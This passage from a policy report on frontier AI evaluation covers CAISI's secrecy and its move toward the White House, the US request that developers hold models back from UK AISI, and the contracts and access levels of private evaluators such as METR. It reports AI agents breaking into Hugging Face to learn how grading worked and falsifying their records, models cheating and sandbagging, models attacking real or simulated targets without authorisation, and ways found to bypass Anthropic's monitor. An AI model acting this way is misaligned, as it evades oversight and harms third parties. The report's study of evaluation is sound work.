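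The public therefore knows what the president ordered but not what the agencies wrote. The government has not said which companies have joined, what they agreed to or whether any model has gone through the process.

### Who the centre answers to

CAISI stopped publishing in the same summer. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported, citing several unnamed people, that the administration had ordered the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the reports. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

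Khanna also asked about the centre's leadership. In April the administration had removed its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna wrote that hostility to Burns's former employer was widely believed to be the reason. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press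 investigation, described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute findings on hacking or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A draft bill would authorise $100 million, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has little chance in this Congress, and that a procedural rule blocked an attempt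 in June to get more money through another bill.

A White House official told The Information that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure American leadership in AI.

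The coordination argument is reasonable up to a point, because at least four agencies and two White House offices now share the work of testing and somebody has to organise them. The centre also had little formal independence to lose, since it belongs to a cabinet department and took its directives from the commerce secretary. The October move can't explain why the centre stopped publishing, because the order to stop reportedly came in June, when the centre still answered to Lutnick. However, a Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to help manage it.

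No one has produced evidence that an official changed a finding, but now that the reports have stopped, outsiders couldn't tell if one had. This is more of a problem because the centre is also the industry's main contact in government and helps developers improve their products. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has publicly called for it to get more funding. These ties don't necessarily bias test results, but the centre needs some way to show that they haven't.

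### The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published a test built on classified knowledge of real attacks, attackers would learn something from it. Publication can also make later scores less meaningful, because developers may train their models on the tasks, deliberately or not. The British institute kept 32 of its 47 hacking challenges for o1 private. Flaws also need to stay secret until they are fixed. CAISI reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI immediately, and the public learned about them in September, long after the fix.

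Confidentiality also affects developers' willingness to take part. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected models and a list of known weaknesses, which it probably would not have done if either might end up in a public report. The executive order therefore promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. The government's own security matters too, since the Congressional Research Service warns that a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could become a target.

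The first argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders catch mistakes. Anyone who reads the two accounts of the o1 test can see that the scores conflict and ask which is right, but nobody outside the government can check a classified benchmark this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch an error.

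Published results are also useful to people who will never see classified ones, such as a hospital choosing a model or a foreign government whose citizens already use it. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, argues that publication helps the United States keep its competitive edge in AI. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat it, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

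The arguments for secrecy are strong for test tasks, working attacks and unrepaired flaws, but much weaker for the name of the model, the dates of access, the number of days the evaluators had, and whether the developer fixed what they found. The o1 report named the model and gave scores while leaving out the British biology results, so partial disclosure is possible. But it described the evaluators' access only as "limited", without giving dates or a number of days, and recorded no fixes. Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question, because developers who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. However, the order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they may learn more about the threshold than the public does.

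The secrecy of the framework itself is the hardest to understand. The rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and how companies become trusted partners could be public without revealing any test tasks. The administration may have specific reasons for withholding them, but it has not given any in its public statements on the framework.

As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take some time, and security agencies would keep the final decision. This arrangement could catch a badly designed test, but the public would still see the results only if the government chose to release them.

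## The UK institute and the American request to withhold models

Like CAISI, UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. Its position is weaker than CAISI's, because Britain has no frontier model of its own and the companies it depends on mostly answer to another government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on these companies' goodwill. For more than two years, this gave it early access to several of the most capable models. In September 2026, news came out that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them.

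### How the institute gained early access

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's and that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In February 2024, UK AISI said it had hired 23 researchers since October and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May its technical team had more than 30 people, and it had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it wanted to test.

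The institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but Politico reported in April that most of the leading developers had not given it their newest models before release. The developers had not committed at Bletchley to handing models over.

Britain seems to have gained part of its early access through the American government. In April 2024 the British and American institutes formed a partnership to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the American institute that August. The two institutes then published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

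The institute also built its own ties with developers. In November 2025 it published tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind signed its memorandum with the institute the next month. Microsoft and the institute announced a partnership on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. By July 2026 the institute was attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use, which requires deeper access than testing a finished model.

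The companies also benefit from the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which a developer would presumably rather learn about in private before launch. But access was patchy even before the American request. Google, for example, gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

### What the tests found, and one that went wrong

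The joint test of o1 measured what the model could do, and the tests that led Anthropic to redesign its filters measured how well its safeguards worked. By 2026 the institute was also testing whether models attack targets that nobody told them to attack, a problem it had seen in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs of a hacking test at the institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that these actions included an attack on a real software project, where a human rejected the model's code, and that investigators found no real-world harm.

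An access agreement has to protect a model with reduced safeguards from theft and, after the events of July, also protect outsiders from the model. The terms need to specify whether the model can reach the open internet, who monitors it while it runs, who can stop it, and how soon the evaluator must warn the developer and anyone affected. UK AISI used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests but no longer does. It contained the July activity within about an hour of discovering it, but discovered it only when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to IT Brief UK, the institute is now adding real-time monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests so that containment does not depend on how the model behaves.

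After the incident, Anthropic paused some external hacking tests and tightened containment and monitoring, eWeek reports. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means a developer now has a defensible safety reason to turn an evaluator away. An evaluator that cannot demonstrate good containment will find it hard to object.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the institute gave it a hacking exercise using Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate everything the tested model deals with. The institute also switched off the filters that normally block unauthorised hacking, to see what Astra would attempt without them. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created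 fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

The 29.2% rate depends on the scenarios the testers chose, and customers get the model with its filters on, so the figure doesn't predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The comparison with other models is more informative. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A developer ought to know before launch if its new model behaves worse than its predecessors on a measure like this.

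OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against "cyber misuse and unauthorized model actions". The institute had measured such unauthorized actions. But OpenAI links the delay to its own finding that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, so it's unclear how much the British results contributed.

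### The June ban on foreign users

Washington had already blocked British users from an American developer's models earlier that summer, before the September request. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an export control directive that barred everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration was concerned, among other things, that adversaries might exploit a possible way past the model's safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

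Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost access without warning. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the administration turned down Britain's request for an exemption. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June.

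Unlike the compulsory directive, what followed was officially voluntary, though the difference is hard to see from outside. In July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most capable hacking models. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called companies' participation "voluntary".

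Executive Order 14409 had also placed the US government ahead of any "other trusted partners" in getting access to covered models. If UK AISI counts as one of those partners, the order intends it to get access after the US government. The order doesn't forbid developers from sharing a model with the institute earlier, but doing so would depart from the arrangement the White House had asked them to join.

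### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access to it. The Financial Times reported this about a week later. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and similar American bodies did have access. Anthropic also reports external testing by METR in its system card, so it had not stopped using outside evaluators altogether.

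Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The restriction does not fully explain the omission because, as eWeek points out, Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, and the institute was still able to test it.

Two other explanations are possible. Anthropic had paused some external hacking tests after the institute's test went wrong in the July incident. Or the White House may already have asked Anthropic to wait. Early coverage treated the decision as the company's own. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) later blamed an order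 from the White House, which it dated only to "last month", meaning September. The public record doesn't establish whether the order came before the launch.

Anthropic reported that, in its own simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The UK institute, whose test had first exposed the behaviour, could not check this improvement before the new model's release.

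On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the office had made the request "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

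The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous to those who have not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation that holds an unguarded copy is another target for thieves. But the two countries' institutes had been testing models together since 2024, and a joint test would have informed the Americans just as soon. The claim about every new model also seems odd, since the UK institute had tested Mythos 5, and had tested Astra before its release. The claim makes more sense if the policy was for the Americans to test first and the British afterwards.

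A rule that only sets who tests first can leave the second evaluator without enough time to test, even if nobody refuses it access. Suppose the developer of Heron finishes the model 28 days before release and the American review takes 25. The British testers would then have three days.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. According to Butcher's summary, the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although earlier reports of the request had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the reversal as allowing, but not requiring, American developers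 to give Britain early access.

Very little of this rests on people speaking under their own names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without testing by UK AISI | De Zoete, by name | Whether Anthropic or the White House made the decision |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait | One person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, speaking to Politico; one British official, speaking to Bloomberg; all unnamed | When it asked, and for which models |
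| The request covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | IT Pro's reading of the Politico report; neither company answered its questions | Whether the institute had already seen any of them |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph | Whether American tests still have to come first |

The request is fairly well established because the British official confirmed it. The reversal is less well established. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about either, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

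Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The Politico and Telegraph stories were published exactly 17 days apart, so the figure probably reflects the time between the stories rather than the length of the suspension. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days by the time the Telegraph published its story.

### Whether access has resumed

The best evidence that it has is its testing of OpenAI's models. On 1 December UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers both models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it calls its hardest to date. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any route in, so a model had to find a weakness they had missed. Both Astra models did.

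The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's hacking safeguards disabled. The public gets the models with the safeguards on, so OpenAI must have arranged special access to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model newer than the ones at issue in September. The White House request concerned only the period before release, and the institute does not say whether it had the model then. The results could come from a full pre-release test or from one that began after launch.

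The September publication of the GPT-6 Astra results doesn't settle the matter either. The results came out four days after the Politico story, but the testing had finished earlier, so their publication doesn't mean OpenAI ignored the request.

There is no public evidence this strong for Anthropic or Google. The institute published an investigation of the July incident on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its own, so the two were evidently still cooperating. But the investigation concerned Mythos 5, which the institute had already tested. It is not publicly known whether the institute has since received an unreleased Claude or Gemini model.

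### How a home government can suspend a promise

The US government can in practice suspend a memorandum between a developer and UK AISI, even though it is not a party to it, because it has power over the developer that Britain lacks. Google DeepMind's memorandum sets no date for access to begin and, like Anthropic's, is not legally binding. A developer could follow an American request to wait, first give the institute access to a model on release day, and still argue that it had honoured the memorandum.

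A binding contract with Britain would help a developer resist a White House request to wait, because the developer could answer that it owed Britain access by a certain date. The contract would help much less against an order. If the White House issued another directive like the one in June, handing over the model would break American law, and the contract would be a poor defence. The difference between a request and an order is also smaller than it seems, because a company that had to switch off two of its models in June will probably not treat a request in September as optional.

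British legislation would meet the same obstacle. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ending the institute's dependence on goodwill would take a new law. Parliament could ban companies from selling models in Britain that the institute had not tested, but it could not make an American company export a model the US government wanted to keep in the country. The company would have to stay out of the British market until Washington agreed, and people in Britain would go without the model, as users did when they lost Fable 5 in June.

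The partnership between the two governments' institutes did not prevent the request, although sharing access to models was one of its aims. The testers seem to have stayed on good terms. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, UK AISI named the American centre as a partner in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The request came from a White House office that neither institute controlled.

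If the Telegraph is right, Britain got its access back through a minister's lobbying. The British government had also lobbied in June, and the administration had refused. The memoranda had not changed in between. Britain is one of America's closest allies and has the best-funded institute of its kind, so a country with less influence in Washington is unlikely to do better.

No government can easily stop the institute from testing models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone with enough computing power can run them without permission. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Around the same time, UK AISI estimated that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to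 seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would therefore learn about a dangerous ability months late. It might never see a model like Mythos 5.1 if the developer kept it within the United States.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should broaden its work, for example by helping private British testing firms grow and developing ways to verify what AI agents do. This would make it less dependent on early access to models. Its testing software, Inspect, already has users in several other national institutes. But British testing firms would need access from the same American developers, and the White House could ask those developers to delay it too.

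A better-drafted memorandum could limit the damage by guaranteeing a minimum number of testing days, counted from the end of any review by the developer's home government. It could also commit the developer to announce when a government has asked it to withhold a model. Washington could still override both terms, but Britain would at least know how much testing time it was losing, and the public would not have to rely on unnamed officials to learn what happened.

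## Testing contracts with private evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get early access to models by signing a contract with the developer. The contract usually gives the developer some control over what the evaluators publish. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 when the model launched, but UK AISI did not.

### How evaluators get access

The developer usually approaches the evaluator first. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4 as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". OpenAI has invited outside testers since GPT-4. It listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent testers it had worked with in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), citing o3 as an example.

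OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work by outsiders. Some run their own tests, which for GPT-5 covered hacking, laboratory planning and scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate). Others review OpenAI's methods. Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helps.

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its two gpt-oss models, so it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated that work, so OpenAI used a methods review, in which outsiders spent several weeks checking the procedure. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

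Evaluators can also ask for access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, and OpenAI announced that METR would assess the agents' behaviour, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invites individual researchers to apply to try upcoming models, but OpenAI may read their prompts and can withdraw access without notice.

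OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says that no compensation depends on the results. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

Short deadlines can leave questions unanswered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised them as tests.

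### Who controls the report

OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from some of its contracts. Under one excerpt, testers may use their results in non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves the publication in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. Another excerpt exempts results from the publicly released version of a model from this approval requirement.

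Suppose an evaluator tests Heron under terms like these. Heron completes 10 of the 100 practice break-ins with its safeguards on and 35 with them off. After the launch, the evaluator can publish the first result freely but needs permission to publish the second, because the public never gets the version without safeguards. The developer therefore has the most control over the result that best shows what Heron can do.

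Evaluators also keep information confidential. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know which developer built it, and they refer to it by a codename. The public may therefore learn about a test only after it ends, if at all.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic defines this as the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic had judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

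METR spent three weeks checking the argument for this conclusion. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its staff asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, mostly for clarification or further evidence. They also used measurements of the model that METR had made for other purposes.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model could tell they were artificial. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

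METR also objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to be dangerous. That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

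The private correspondence eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic explained how it had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, which led METR to downgrade one objection. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method of another experiment. The problems suggested that the model was less capable of hidden sabotage than reported, but they also made METR suspect errors elsewhere.

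METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A review before release would not have had this evidence. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%.

Anthropic could veto publication of the review but did not. METR made only one change for secrecy, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained.

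### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a software store OpenAI had given them for downloading packages.

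METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and they also tried to falsify their own records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of them small experiments.

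The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

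The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

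OpenAI and METR had agreed in advance on seven questions about the models and their behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of its own investigation, how training had produced the behaviour, and events after 13 July, when the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The resulting account of what the agents did is unusually detailed, but the public can't use it to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

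### When rivals test each other

In a different arrangement in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released. Brundage and colleagues list this exchange among several promising but early developments in outside assessment.

A rival company has advantages as an evaluator, including the staff and computing power for experiments like the gpt-oss fine-tuning, which few independent groups could repeat. It also has private tests that the other company has not seen and so cannot have trained its models on. If Anthropic's models behave well on Anthropic's tests but badly on OpenAI's, Anthropic learns of a gap in its own testing.

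But a rival is a poor choice for deep access, because a developer would be reluctant to show a competitor an unreleased model, its training data or its internal workings. The usual precautions don't help much either. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators who have worked inside one developer can join a competitor, but a rival's testers already work for a competitor.

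Rival companies that test each other's models have mixed motives. A company could win customers by writing a harsh report, but its rival will be reporting on it too, and both benefit if the public trusts the industry. These exchanges are therefore better for improving each company's tests than for reassuring outsiders.

### What each level of access can show

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

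| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including earlier checkpoints and versions that do not refuse; read its chain of thought; switch filters on and off | The model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of its safeguards | Whether there are obvious weaknesses, with basic assurance about the rest |
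| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on chosen data; see the probabilities of possible next words; see how the filters score a message | How the developer ran its own tests; how it configures the model in use | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and where its safeguards fail |
| AL3 | Read and alter the model's internal activity; choose what fine-tuning rewards; test the filters separately | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate assessment, including abilities that questions may never bring out |

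The proposal would give evaluators at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Apollo's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short to qualify as AL1. At the time of the proposal, no outside evaluator had tested a model with secret weights at AL3. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

An evaluator with shallow access can miss a dangerous ability that the model rarely shows. Suppose Heron responds to a certain request with a working attack once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing the attack, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. That could take too long in a week of testing, but an attacker may have months. With AL2 access, the evaluator can use the model's probabilities to calculate how likely a particular short answer is, even if the model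 never gives it during testing.

A model may also underperform on purpose. If Heron recognises a test and holds back without mentioning it in its chain of thought, an AL1 evaluator sees a low score and may conclude that Heron lacks the skill. An AL2 evaluator can train Heron on successful break-ins and see whether the score jumps. An AL3 evaluator can also check Heron's internal activity for signs that it is holding back. These methods can fail too, so even an AL3 evaluator can't be sure that an ability is absent.

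One kind of access can't always replace another. If Heron has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, an evaluator with complete documentation but no view of the model's internals may never find the phrase. More access can also make a model look less dangerous, because evaluators with enough time can rerun a test that gave an alarming result and discover that the result was a mistake.

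The three levels concern what a model can do, so they are less useful for judging how a company uses the model internally. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could not query the main model, but they learned a lot from its transcripts.

### Working inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose covering this internal use with embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its live systems, staff and documents.

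METR's three-week trial at Anthropic in March 2026 shows what hands-on testing can add to a review on paper. METR had recommended in its Opus 4.6 review that someone attack the company's monitoring. Its tester found a setting that let agents bypass the monitor, and also found that the monitor missed the work of subagents, the helpers an AI agent delegates tasks to. The tester also found basic tricks for fooling the monitor that were "extremely effective and robust". Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses, and according to METR (2026), none of them severely undermined the main claims in the risk report.

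Embedded evaluators can follow up an unexpected finding by asking the engineer who built the system, and can test a repair under real conditions. If an incident occurs, they already know the systems and have legal agreements in place. Embedding can also be more secure than remote testing, because sensitive material stays on the company's machines.

Embedding evaluators in a company creates risks for it. They may overhear trade secrets or learn how engineers solve problems, and a confidentiality agreement can't easily contain either. Their attacks on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt work. A court could also demand their findings, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If embedding remains voluntary, developers can avoid this legal risk by refusing to invite evaluators.

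There are few evaluators, so anyone working inside one company is not testing another company's models. Their findings can also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their internal systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They point out that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

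By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI had then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support. If the companies keep these promises, outsiders will see much more than they did in either trial. But evaluators who spend years in the same office may come to see things as the company does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating them, or having colleagues based elsewhere review their findings.

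### Whether dependence softens the findings

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that needing a developer's goodwill put pressure on them. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls" on drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by its substantive conclusions.

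However, METR's published reports have been fairly critical. Its Opus 4.6 review recorded serious doubts about Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again criticised an argument by Anthropic, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its Opus 4.6 review after Anthropic revised the risk report, but it published both versions and a list of what it had removed, so readers can check whether the revisions justified the changes.

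This evidence has an obvious limit, since the public sees only the reports that nobody blocked.

Publishing the terms of each engagement helps readers see how much control the developer had. METR disclosed Anthropic's veto and said it wanted future developers to have only the power to redact. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had no stated veto but could redact any non-public information, which was still a broad power because nearly all the evidence was non-public. But METR could describe the terms and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable explanation. It reported no such removals beyond those it noted in the text.

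Developers had less control over the earlier report, which METR could publish without approval from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies could still approve which non-public evidence it used, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary.

Independent funding removes some of the pressure. METR is funded mainly by donations, including money from pooled funds, which combine gifts from many donors. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was open to donations from AI company employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. It has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier developers. It still relies on free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face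 investigation. Donations could in principle cover that cost, but they can't give METR access to unreleased models.

Common standards could spare evaluators from negotiating their independence for each test. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for third-party evaluators, has published minimum conditions for outside testing, including enough technical access to carry out the assessment. For embedded assessments, it wants evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome. METR's Opus 4.6 review was not an embedded assessment, but if it had been, Anthropic's veto would have broken the condition on editorial control.

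Developers are also writing guidance. The Frontier Model Forum has published initial best practices, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests. The technical advice is useful because developers know a lot about testing their models, but they are less suited to deciding how independent their own examiners should be. Brundage and colleagues propose adding standard contract terms, to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

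An evaluator with independent funding and full editorial control still needs the developer's invitation to test the next model. After a critical report, the developer can fulfill the contract and then choose a different evaluator. This would be harder if the developer had publicly committed to several tests by the same evaluator, on dates agreed in advance, because it would have to break that commitment openly.

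## The White House Accord and its promise of external auditors

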